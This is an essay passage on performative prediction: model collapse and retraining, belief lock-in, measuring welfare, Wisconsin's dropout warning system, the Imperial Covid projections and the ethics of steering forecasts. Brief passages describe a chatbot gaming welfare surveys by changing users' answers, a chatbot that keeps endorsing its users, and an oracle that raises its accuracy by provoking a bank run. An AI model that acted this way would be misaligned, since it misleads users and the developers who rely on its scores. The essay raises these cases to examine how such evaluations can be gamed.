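Hardt connects these findings to his theory that retraining recovers a stable signal, with human text as the signal. Let P* be the probabilities with which each word follows a given passage in human text, and let P_t be the model's probabilities after t rounds of retraining. In round t, a share λ_t of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. With unlimited data, the new model exactly matches this mixture, so

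P_{t+1} − P* = λ_t(P_t − P*).

Each round of training multiplies the gap between the model and human text by the share of the data that the model generated. If that share is always 90%, the gap falls to less than a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. A small but steady supply of human text is enough to keep shrinking the gap, even if the model generates most of the data.

The share of fresh human text can even shrink, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. If it makes up 1/2 of the data in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap still goes to zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original gap remains. Hardt's condition for the gap to close is that the shares add up to infinity, unless one round uses only human text.

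Keeping all the old data makes any initial error last longer. Suppose a developer adds a fixed amount of text to a growing pool each round, a tenth of it human and the rest generated. Hardt shows that the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten billion times as many rounds. Keeping the old data does no harm if the original pool was human text and the first model matched it, because there is then no initial error.

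Hardt's calculation leaves out the chance losses that make rare diseases disappear. With unlimited data and no human text, his model would stay as it was. His result explains how human text pulls a model back, and the experiments on collapse show what happens without human text.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that help to generate and select their own training data, including a router that determines which responses its next version will learn from. The paper calls performative stability "a meaningful target" for these systems because retraining can reach it and because it lies close to the performative optimum when the system's influence is mild. Both reasons concern the loss the system minimizes, so they support stability as a welfare goal only if that loss measures welfare.

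Avoiding collapse likewise shows only that training is stable. If 30% of the human answers to a medical question recommend a useless treatment, a model that has fully recovered P*, the distribution of human answers, will recommend it 30% of the time. This is better than producing nonsense, but fresh human data cannot make the model's answers better than the human answers it learns from.

### When the human text changes too

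Hardt's analysis assumes that P* stays the same, but people who read a model's answers may start to repeat them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. It argues that this could reduce the diversity of people's beliefs and make false ones permanent. The researchers tested this in simulations and in records of real conversations with GPT models. In the conversations, diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, but people may also have started using the new versions for different tasks.

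A small calculation shows why fresh human text might not prevent this. Suppose 20% of what people write about a topic repeats a false claim, and a model repeats it in 60% of its answers. Each round, developers retrain the model on 10% fresh human text and 90% model output, so the model's rate moves a tenth of the way towards the human rate. People also read the model's answers, and their rate moves a tenth of the way towards the model's.

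| Round | People who repeat the claim | Model answers that repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 24% | 56% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% |

If the model had not influenced people, it would have come down to 20%. Instead, the false claim becomes twice as common among people as it was at the start. If people moved towards the model three times as fast, both would settle at 50%. Any level from 0% to 100% is stable if people and the model agree on it, even though the data contain fresh human text in every round. A developer who compared the final model with new human writing would find an exact match.

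## What would an evaluation of welfare have to add?

An evaluation of welfare has to compare the world a model has produced with the world some other choice would have produced. Monitoring a stable system gives information only about the first. Suppose an employment office has told jobseekers for years that they have a 40% chance of finding work within six months, and 40% of them do. Those records could fit very different responses to the forecast.

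| True chance of finding work when the office announces p | If it announces 40% | If it announces 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p (hopeful forecasts encourage people) | 40% | 60% |
| 0.4 (forecasts have no effect) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 − 0.5p (hopeful forecasts make people complacent) | 40% | 20% |

Each row is a different distribution map, but all three produce the same data as long as the office announces 40%. Ten more years of records would make the estimate of the 40% more precise, but they wouldn't show whether a different forecast would help more people find work.

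A system that is still changing provides more information. Hardt shows how to recover the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. Under the rule in the top row, an office that starts by announcing 80% then announces 60% and then 50%. The second change is half the size of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. Subtracting half of 80% from 60% leaves 20%, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast. The office can now work out the employment rate for any announcement, if the response is linear.

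Once the office has settled at 40%, both changes are zero and their ratio is undefined. The method becomes unreliable well before that. With 1,000 jobseekers per round, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.5 points, more than the true change of 1.25 points between the fifth and sixth announcements. Hardt also points out that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if the environment drifts. For example, if an improving economy raises the 20% to 25% before the last round, the office announces 55% instead of 50% and calculates a feedback strength of 0.25, half the true value.

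An institution that wants to know about alternatives therefore has to use records from before the system settled, or disturb the system on purpose. Gao and colleagues make small changes to a deployed policy to estimate how the data respond. They warn that errors in earlier models affect the data for later ones, so an analyst who counts only the latest round's sampling error will be overconfident. Small disturbances also reveal little about models that are very different from the current one.

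### What to measure

The quantity that an evaluation needs is

W(θ) − W(θ′),

where θ is the deployed model and θ′ is the alternative, which can be another model or no model at all.

W needs an outcome defined without reference to prediction error. For the employment office, this might be the share of jobseekers in paid work a year later. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) separates three things that studies of chatbots can easily confuse. A chatbot repeatedly endorsing what a user says is a behaviour of the system, the user asking it for advice more often is a change in use, and the user being less satisfied with human relationships is an outcome. The paper adds that researchers should specify what would count as an adverse change, and why.

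The evaluation also needs people who got θ′. The same paper describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot researchers assigned made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the cause is unclear. Heavy use may have made them lonely, for example, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

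An evaluation of welfare would have to measure outcomes in a way the system can't influence. Tax records would show who is in work, whatever forecasts the office's software had given them. A satisfaction survey inside the software would miss everyone who had stopped logging in, and the remaining users would judge their job search by expectations that the forecasts had helped to set.

An average can hide opposite effects on different groups. If a forecast raises employment by six points among people under 40 and lowers it by six points among an equal number of older people, the average effect is zero. The office should name the groups in advance. Even if the forecast affects no group, checking 20 of them after the results are in gives a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect at the usual 5% level.

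The follow-up has to be long enough for the outcome to happen. A forecast that frightens people into taking the first job they find could raise employment after three months and lower it after twelve, once the unsuitable jobs have ended. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that developers should optimize language models for well-being, proposes contacting users again days or weeks after a conversation. It recommends established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside outcomes specific to the user's decision.

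### Randomised deployment

The most direct way to estimate W(θ) − W(θ′) is for the office to assign each jobseeker to θ or θ′ by lottery and compare employment a year later. Because the assignment doesn't depend on age, skill or motivation, the two groups differ only by chance, apart from the model. The comparison should include everyone in each group, even people who ignored the forecast. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* did this, counting every student in the trial however little they had used the app. Keeping only the enthusiastic users would have reintroduced the differences in motivation that the lottery removes.

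Randomising individuals gives the wrong answer when one person's prediction affects somebody else. Suppose 200 jobseekers compete for 100 vacancies, and half of them get a forecast that makes them apply faster. They take 60 of the jobs and the others take 40, so the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But if the office gave everyone the forecast, there would still be only 100 jobs. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) make the general point in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that, when people affect each other, changing one person's prediction can affect that person differently from deploying a new model for everyone. A trial can also understate the effect. In the drought example, sending a hopeful forecast to one household would have no effect on the reservoir, but sending it to the whole town would fill it.

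The usual remedy is to randomise whole communities or markets, so that people who compete or cooperate with each other all get the same model. This makes the estimates much less precise. Suppose 40 towns with 500 jobseekers each take part, and differences between towns account for 2% of the variation in who finds work. By a standard formula, these 20,000 people give about as much information as 1,800 would if the office could randomise individuals. Commuters may also carry the effects from one town to the next. And if a forecast reaches a whole country at once, no town goes without it, so there is no comparison group.

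Institutions may also be unable or unwilling to randomise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of lenders, which would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how the rates affect repayment, something that regulation doesn't currently permit.

### Learning from past predictions

An institution that can't run a trial may still learn something from predictions it has already made. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study a method they call predicting from predictions. The institution records each person's features x, the prediction ŷ and the outcome y, and trains a second model to predict y from both x and ŷ. It then replaces the old predictions with those of a new predictor, and the second model estimates what would happen. The method aims to learn

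E[y | x, do(ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for people with features x if the institution sets their prediction to ŷ. The same conditions apply if y is replaced by a measure of how much each person benefits, so the method can in principle estimate welfare as well as error.

Training a second model on people's features and the old predictor's predictions generally fails to show what effects a new predictor would have if the old one always gave the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose the old predictor outputs ŷ = x, and the average outcome is also x. The outcome might depend entirely on the features, entirely on the prediction, or partly on each, and we can't tell which from any amount of data because x and ŷ never differ. In simulations based on census data, including the old predictions as an input in such a case made the second model worse at anticipating a new predictor's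 effects.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of predictions can be recovered under any of three conditions:

- The predictor includes some randomness, such as noise that protects privacy. People with the same features then get different predictions, and their outcomes show the effect. The conclusions cover only predictions that the noise could have produced.
- The predictor is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. Suppose it announces x + x² and the average outcome is x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of x is a straight line, the curve can only come from the prediction, so each unit of prediction adds 0.5 to the outcome. If the direct effect might itself be curved, this conclusion no longer follows.
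- The predictor sorts people into categories. If everything else changes smoothly, a sudden change in outcomes at the boundary between two categories must come from the label. Estimating the effect far from the boundary requires a further assumption, that features and labels contribute to the outcome separately.

All three results assume that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person. They also require a record of the predictions, which few standard datasets include. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the method for small, gradual updates, because the estimates depend more on these assumptions the more a new predictor differs from the old one.

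### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's public schools show how difficult it is to tell whether an accurate system helps people. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, and recommended that schools attend to the high-risk students first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who received a prediction in eighth grade and whose graduation outcomes were known.

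The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. But the scores were much too low, and more so for some students than others. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would have reached White students before non-White students who were equally at risk.

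None of this shows whether the predictions helped. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a high-risk label should be a self-negating prophecy, because it is meant to bring a student help that makes dropping out less likely. If schools had helped every high-risk student enough, the labels would have stopped predicting who dropped out.

To estimate the effect of the label, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design. The department added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's score and labelled the student high-risk if the total was below 0.785. A student at 0.784 is almost identical to one at 0.786, but only the first gets the label. The researchers fitted a line to graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. They limited the analysis to districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, and repeated it with narrower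 and wider bands of students around the cutoff.

| Distance from the cutoff | Students | Estimated effect of the high-risk label on graduation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to +15.5 |
| Up to 0.01 (main estimate) | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Up to 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval includes no effect and a small harmful one. In Farina and Perdomo's example of schools, a tiny change in a prediction causes a jump in a student's chance of graduating. Such a jump is plausible for a system like this one, but the Wisconsin data don't establish that it happened.

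The design passed the usual checks. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, as they might if someone had adjusted them to give students a particular label, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. There was too little data to show which groups of students benefited. The estimates were −0.1 points for girls, 1.8 for non-White students and 2.8 for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and every interval included zero.

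The researchers also tried predicting from predictions, using the yearly changes in the state's model as a source of randomness. Adding the state's predictions to the students' features did not detectably change how well they could predict graduation, and the squared error was 0.052 either way. They caution that the yearly changes may not have been random enough for the test to detect an effect.

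Even a precise estimate at the cutoff would not equal W(θ) − W(θ′) for the whole system. It would apply to students near the cutoff and provide little evidence about a student whose score was 0.3. A transfer between students could also look like a gain. If a school has ten tutoring places and the label moves one of them from a student just above the cutoff to one just below it, the estimate will show a difference between them even though the school has tutored the same number of students.

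Graduation rates may also miss some of what the label did to students. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students in Wisconsin wrote that being called "high risk" discourages students who are already struggling. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so if the label did help, the state would not know which responses to repeat.

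Trials that randomise whole schools come closer to comparing outcomes with and without a system. Perdomo and colleagues describe two such trials of other early warning systems. One covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students, and after a year it found slightly less chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. The other covered 41 schools over two years and had similar results. Neither lasted long enough to follow new high-school students to graduation.

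The Wisconsin study also compared the system with a cheaper alternative. The researchers trained one model on everything they knew about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Each model selected the 11% of students it considered most at risk. Of these students, 61% of the detailed model's selection graduated, compared with 68% of the simpler model's, so the detailed model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help adds five percentage points to the graduation chance of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates, about 360 in a year group of 65,000. Under that assumption, which the study did not test, the extra accuracy adds nothing to welfare. However, the simpler model would overlook struggling students in successful districts.

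### What current evaluations measure

Recent benchmarks for well-being mostly rate what an AI system does, not what happens to the people who use it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is an example.

 

Their benchmark contains 809 measures of behaviour, such as whether a model guides a student towards an answer or simply does the task. They tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and a language model judged the transcripts. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

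That agreement supports the judgements about what happened in the conversations. It can't show that anyone learned more or felt better, because the users were simulated. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that evaluations must ultimately relate these behaviours to validated human outcomes. Until researchers do that, the scores are best read as predictions about welfare. They still have practical advantages over user ratings, since a developer can test a model before release and the score doesn't depend on the simulated users' approval.

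*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, most of them from outside researchers. It looked for seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped a product's adoption or a law required them. The review covers reports only up to October 2025, and it left out effects on people and society, which depend on how a model is used, so it does not show how often developers measure those effects. But the topics it did cover are easier to study, because a developer can often assess them without following any users.

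Audits of recommender systems can get closer to people's experience by asking them about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users for their reactions to particular posts. The users' answers are more informative than clicks, but they don't show how their lives went over the following months.

### Noise, delay and gaming

Measures of welfare are noisier than measures of accuracy. In Wisconsin, the estimate of accuracy used data from 215,000 students, while the main estimate of the label's effect used only 1,888. The accuracy estimate is more precise, but it can't replace the estimate of the effect because it measures something different. Better planning would have reduced the noise. A cutoff design has to estimate a trend on each side of the cutoff, which makes its estimate of the effect much less precise. A lottery among the same 1,888 students would have had a margin of error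 of about 3.5 points instead of 6.8. With 6,000 students, fewer than the system labelled high-risk in a typical year group, the margin would have been about two points.

Delay is harder to avoid. A student who gets a score in eighth grade won't graduate for more than four years, and a chatbot may be obsolete before a one-year follow-up ends. People also drop out during the wait. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37%, took part the second time. Dropout on this scale can skew the results. Suppose half of a group is doing well, and 50% of those people answer a follow-up survey but only 25% of the others do. Then 37.5% of the group answers, and two thirds of the answers come from people who are doing well. The study used a statistical correction for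 dropout, but such corrections rest on assumptions about why people drop out.

Early measures can help if researchers have checked that these measures predict the later outcome. The school trials show why this check is necessary: absence fell slightly, but grades and suspensions did not change. A company that updates its model every few months could also keep a randomly chosen group of people on an older version, or without the product, for a year or more. This would measure the effect of the whole series of updates, even though no single model lasted long enough to study on its own.

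Not every system needs this much work. Fybish and Susnjak say that practitioners lack a straightforward way to judge how strongly a model affects outcomes and how serious the effects are, and they propose a grid that combines the two. An institution could use the grid to reserve long trials for models whose effects are both strong and serious.

People or systems may game any measure they gain from improving. An employment office that has to report how many clients are in work after a year could push clients into temporary jobs in the eleventh month, or persuade those who are hardest to place to leave the register. Measuring earnings over two years makes the first tactic less useful, and counting everyone the lottery assigned removes the benefit of the second. Accuracy can be gamed too, as when the oracle improved its score by making a bank run more likely.

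The risk grows when a measure of welfare becomes a training target. *Position* suggests that developers could eventually train models on follow-up surveys, once researchers have validated them. A chatbot trained this way could raise its score by improving people's lives or by persuading them to rate their lives more favourably. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* warns that no single score can settle every question about a user's interests. A developer could therefore keep some measures out of training, such as health records or reports from friends who don't use the chatbot. If the survey scores rose while these measures stayed flat or fell, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to change people's survey answers.

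## Should a predictor choose the better world, and who decides which is better?

An institution that can measure welfare still has to decide whether to use that knowledge when it makes predictions. In the drought example, forecasts that 10% or 90% of households would save water both came true, but the reservoir lasted the summer only after the forecast of 90%. In *Managing Performative Models* (2023), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two ways of dealing with models that influence what they predict. Mitigation seeks stable, accurate predictions by building a model's effects into the model itself. Appraisal judges a model partly by the consequences of publishing it. A water company that only mitigates can announce either forecast, because both are accurate, whereas one that uses appraisal would count the empty reservoir against the forecast of 10%.

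### A pandemic model that may have changed the pandemic

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published projections of how Covid-19 would spread in the UK and the US under different policies. One graph showed that patients would need far more critical-care beds than hospitals had, even with measures to slow the virus. According to van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, the model may have changed the course of the pandemic by influencing three groups:

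- Scientific advisers. The UK government's advisory group had been offering ministers a choice of measures. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it made a single recommendation, to close schools at once.
- Ministers. The government changed its strategy on 16 March, right after the paper came out, and adopted almost all the measures the team had recommended within days.
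- The public. People who saw the projections may have cut their contacts more than the rules required.

The evidence for the first two is mainly the order of events, which fits the explanation well but doesn't show what the government would have done without the paper. The third is more speculative. People in many places did reduce their contacts before any rules took effect, but they could have been reacting to case numbers.

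Critics later called the model too pessimistic because deaths and infections stayed below its projections for a country that took no further action. Van Basshuysen and colleagues answer that these projections were conditional, so outcomes in a country that did act can't refute them.

The best argument for mitigation is that an accurate forecast is useful to people whatever they value, and that models which leave out people's reactions are often wrong. Epidemic models tend to overestimate how far a disease will spread, because governments and individuals change their behaviour as things get worse. Economists have had some success building these reactions into models of Covid-19, but the reactions are hard to predict. Germany, for example, limited gatherings to one household plus one other person. Under this rule, someone could see a different friend every evening for a month and have 30 contacts,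 or always see the same friend and have one. Which is more typical depends on how seriously people take the threat, which depends partly on the projections they have seen. It can also change as people tire of restrictions.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare appraising an epidemic model to appraising a doctor. A doctor tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and exercising little. He changes his habits and survives. Nobody would think less of the doctor because he survived, or because she couldn't say exactly how long he would live with his new habits. If we judge an epidemic model only by whether its warnings come true, a model that helps to prevent a disaster will look like a poor guide to preventing the next one.

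Appraising a model also means counting its bad effects. The Imperial projections concentrated on deaths and hospital beds, which may have drawn attention away from economic and psychological harm. Scepticism about the projections may also have made ministers more reluctant to order the short lockdown that their advisers were calling for in autumn 2020.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues limit appraisal to judging a model after its release. They argue that modellers shouldn't consider its likely influence when they build, select or deploy it: "there should be no wishful modelling". Van Basshuysen's later article, *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), defends the stronger claim that influencing the world can sometimes be a model's purpose. In any case, it may be hard to keep judging models separate from designing them. If funders praise teams whose past models changed people's behaviour, teams that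 favour alarming assumptions could win more funding, even if no modeller sets out to alarm anyone.

### Is accuracy neutral?

A water company that obeyed the rule against wishful modelling could not choose 90% for the sake of the reservoir. But Góis and colleagues argue that the company can't stay neutral by only forecasting when several forecasts would be correct, because publishing any of them helps determine which world people live in. The company is therefore doing mechanism design, whether it means to or not. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of a game so that the players' own choices lead to a desired result. Even if the company only retrains, its starting forecast determines whether the reservoir lasts.

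The company could instead report how many households, before hearing any forecast, plan to save. Góis and colleagues point out that people may mistake this for a forecast of what will happen afterwards, and that the number of such reports can determine the outcome. Suppose a traffic service's first bulletin says there is no chance of a jam on the bridge, and each later bulletin is based on drivers' latest plans. Each bulletin reverses those plans, so there will be a jam if the service stops after an odd number of bulletins and none if it stops after an even number.

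This argument shows that a forecaster can't avoid influencing the outcome, but not that it should pick the outcome it likes best. Suppose two polls would each come true if a newspaper published them, one giving a candidate 48% of the vote and the other giving her 53%. Both would be honest, but a newspaper that published the one it thought better would be choosing the winner. That would be an abuse, even though choosing the better outcome seems obviously right in a drought, when nearly everyone wants a full reservoir. A lottery or a rule fixed in advance would be fairer for the election, but using a lottery in the drought would leave the town without water half the time.

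### Rewarding good outcomes

A designer who wants a system to aim at welfare can write welfare into the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) contrasts forecasting, which squared error rewards, with steering people towards good outcomes. If y is 1 when things go well and 0 when they don't, a loss that rewards only steering is 1 − y, or equivalently −y. The prediction doesn't appear in this loss, so accuracy isn't rewarded. The system picks whichever output makes a good outcome most likely, so it is a decision-maker even if its output looks like a forecast.

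Combining the two aims doesn't necessarily produce a compromise. Suppose again that jobseekers find work with frequency 0.2 + 0.5p when an employment office announces a chance of p. The only honest announcement is 40%. Let the loss be (y − p)² − λy, where λ is the weight on finding work. Its expected value is

0.2(1 − λ) + (0.1 − 0.5λ)p.

If λ is below 0.2, this score is lowest at p = 0, and 20% of people find work. If λ is above 0.2, it is lowest at p = 1, and 70% find work. At 0.2, every announcement scores the same. No value of λ makes the honest forecast the unique best choice, and a small change in λ across 0.2 switches the office from forecasting that no one will find work to forecasting that everyone will.

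Retraining would not find these optima, but Kim and Perdomo's method accounts for the effect of predictions. It learns a model p̃(x, ŷ), which estimates the chance of a good outcome for a person with features x if the institution makes decision ŷ. Anyone with a loss function can then use the model to work out the recommended decision for each person. If these decisions are nearly optimal for every loss in some collection, the model is a performative omnipredictor for that collection.

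Suppose a school has two equally common types of student, coded x = +1 and x = −1, and offers two kinds of support, coded ŷ = +1 and ŷ = −1. A student graduates with probability 0.5 + 0.3xŷ, which is 80% if the support matches the student's type and 20% if it doesn't. A logistic regression that gives type and support separate effects will predict 50% for everyone, because neither makes any difference on average, so the school can't use it to decide which support to give each student. An omnipredictor has to capture enough of the interaction between type and support to be useful to a school that wants students to graduate, and it would be equally useful to a school that wanted them to fail.

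The method starts with a rough model and looks for a loss and a decision rule where the model's estimate of the loss differs noticeably from the loss in the data. It corrects the model and repeats until every such difference is at most ε. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. The real loss of the recommended decisions is at most ε above the model's estimate.
2. By the model's own estimate, no other rule has a lower loss than the recommended one.
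3. For any rule in the class used for comparison, the model's estimate is at most ε above the real loss.

So the recommended decisions come within 2ε of the best rule in the class, however complicated people's real responses are.

The guarantee has limits. Kim and Perdomo's learning algorithm needs data from a trial that assigned decisions randomly. It covers yes-or-no outcomes and a finite list of decisions, and it assumes that decisions don't change people's features. It also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, which rules out droughts and bank runs. A school can ask for a model that still works if its mix of students changes in ways it specified beforehand, but not if students start to respond differently to the same support. The method doesn't determine which loss to use. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* observes that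 once people judge predictions by how desirable their consequences are, the predictions express value judgements.

### Misleading people for their own good

The school can steer without saying anything false when ŷ is a kind of support, but steering with a forecast that people believe can amount to lying. For example, the employment office would help more people into work by falsely promising everyone a job than by giving the honest forecast. Góis and colleagues rule out deliberately wrong predictions as unethical, but someone who cares only about employment might ask what is wrong with this one.

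One answer is that the lie may stop working. If only a share t of jobseekers believe the office, announcing 100% leads to an employment rate of 0.2 + 0.5t. Once t falls below 0.4, this is lower than the 40% the office could have achieved with honest forecasts that everyone trusted. Since three in ten jobseekers would find the promise false, trust could fall quickly.

Another answer would hold even if trust never fell. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) describes the objection that scientists who deliberately use models to steer the public present their own values as "following the science", so citizens and policymakers lose the chance to weigh the options for themselves. On this view, influence is never a legitimate purpose for a model, and steering seriously threatens democracy.

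The objection is stronger against false forecasts than against a choice among true ones. A useful test is whether the forecaster could explain its choice publicly and still be believed. The water company could say, "Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both have come true, and we chose 90% because that way the reservoir will last." Households would still have reason to expect their neighbours to save. If the office said that it announces 100% to keep people's spirits up, nobody would believe the forecast. Passing this test doesn't make a choice legitimate, though. The newspaper could openly admit that it chose the poll that elected its favourite, and voters would still have good reason to object.

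### Influence as power

How much a predictor could do to people, for good or ill, depends on how far it can move them. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2022) gave a measure of this in *Performative Power*. Let z(u) be the data about person u as things stand, and z_f(u) the data about the same person if a firm took action f, such as changing its algorithm. A firm's performative power over n people is

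P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over all n people and dist is a chosen measure of distance. In words, it is the largest average change that any of the available actions could cause.

Suppose the employment office currently announces 40%, and the distance is 1 if a person's employment status changes and 0 if it doesn't. If a higher forecast never keeps anyone from getting a job, announcing 100% would change the result for 30% of jobseekers and announcing 0% would change it for 20%. The office's performative power is 0.3, the larger of the two shares. The measure ignores whether a change is good or bad, so an office that could put 30% of people out of work would have the same power as one that could find jobs for 30%.

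Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that performative power limits how much a firm can lower its loss by steering. A firm with none can only predict people's behaviour, not change it, like a seller too small to affect the market price. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase it, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because users can leave a firm that tries to steer them for the other. That last result assumes the firms act separately. If both buy their forecasts from the same supplier, switching firms doesn't protect users from a change the supplier makes.

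The power of a scientific prediction depends as much on how many people believe it as on how many hear it. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* gives the example of a forecast of bank failure that has little power because few people hear it and few of those believe it. The employment office's power falls from 0.3 to 0.03 if only one jobseeker in ten believes its forecasts.

### Four policies for an influential predictor

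An institution whose predictions affect people has four main options.

| Policy | What the water company would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the effect | Keep whichever forecast retraining reached | A bad forecast that comes true looks like a success |
| Choose the best honest fixed point | Announce 90% | There may be no honest forecast, or only bad ones |
| Publish conditional forecasts | Say what will happen to the reservoir if few, half or most households save | People may not know which condition will hold |
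| Limit the predictor's influence | Give the forecast only to its engineers | The town loses the good that a public forecast could do |

Ignoring a prediction's effect on the outcome is reasonable when the effect is tiny. But King and Mertens point out in their work on the ethics of prediction that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signals, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the results. A company whose forecast of 10% came true could show regulators a perfect record.

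Choosing among honest fixed points avoids deception, but the company has to know how people will respond and have a standard of welfare that the public accepts. Sometimes there is no good fixed point to choose. The bridge has no single honest forecast. In Góis and colleagues' three-player chain, the only forecast that comes true is that everyone defects. The employment office's only honest forecast leaves 60% of people without work.

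In such cases, the institution can try to change people's circumstances instead of distorting the forecast. Suppose coaching would add 15 percentage points to every jobseeker's chance, so that the frequency becomes 0.35 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is then 70%, because 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. Without coaching, the office could reach that result only with a false forecast. Half of the 30-point gain comes from the coaching itself, and half comes from the encouragement of a higher forecast that people can believe. Coaching costs more than lying, which is one reason to expect pressure on forecasters to lie.

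Conditional forecasts leave the choice to other people. The Imperial team published one for each combination of policies, which works well when a government can pick the condition. A household can't control how many others save water, so if it hears that the reservoir will last if 90% of the town saves, it still has to guess what everyone else will do. Góis and colleagues add that people may ignore a set of scenarios because it is too complicated. Whoever selects the scenarios also has some influence, since few people will ask about an option that isn't on the list.

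Limiting a predictor's influence can mean restricting who sees its predictions, how much weight officials may give them, or what it may predict. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's *Making a Murderer* describes an ideal tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, which would predict only from causes of crime that don't depend on its prediction. The paper also proposes holding developers and users accountable for harm when a tool departs from this ideal. In practice, it may be hard to use court records to tell which causes depend on the prediction, for the same reasons it was hard to separate features from predictions in the last section. Even if a tool separated these causes perfectly, a high score could still affect a judge.

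No policy suits every case. Conditional forecasts are the best default when a known decision-maker can choose the condition and be held accountable for it. When thousands of people have to coordinate and nearly all of them want the same result, it is better to announce the best honest forecast and explain the choice. When people disagree about the result, as in an election, the stronger case is for limiting the forecaster's power. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) spreads the responsibility over developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. That seems right, because developers often don't control who acts on a forecast, and those who do act on it often don't know that other forecasts would also have come true.

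### Whose preferences count when preferences change?

All of this assumes a standard for which world is better. One natural standard is what the affected people want, but a system can also change what they want. In the earlier chatbot example, version A scored 7 throughout, while version B scored 4 by users' original standards and 9 by the standards they acquired from using it.

Jon Elster studied this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference adapts to what he can get, through a process he doesn't notice or control. Elster concludes that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of how well off someone is. He distinguishes adaptation from learning partly by whether the preference reverts when the old options return. A company could test for adaptation by taking version B away for three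 months and then asking users which version they want. If they go back to preferring A, their preference for B was probably largely habit. The test isn't decisive, because a preference caused by lasting damage wouldn't revert either.

Amartya Sen was concerned with people who expect little because they have always had little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers rated their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen proposes looking at people's capabilities instead of relying on their own reports. Capabilities are what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life.

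Changes in what people are able to do can distinguish cases that ratings can't. A chatbot that teaches people to enjoy difficult poetry gives them a new ability, while one that makes honest answers unbearable takes away their ability to learn from criticism. But somebody has to decide which capabilities matter, and users may reject those choices.

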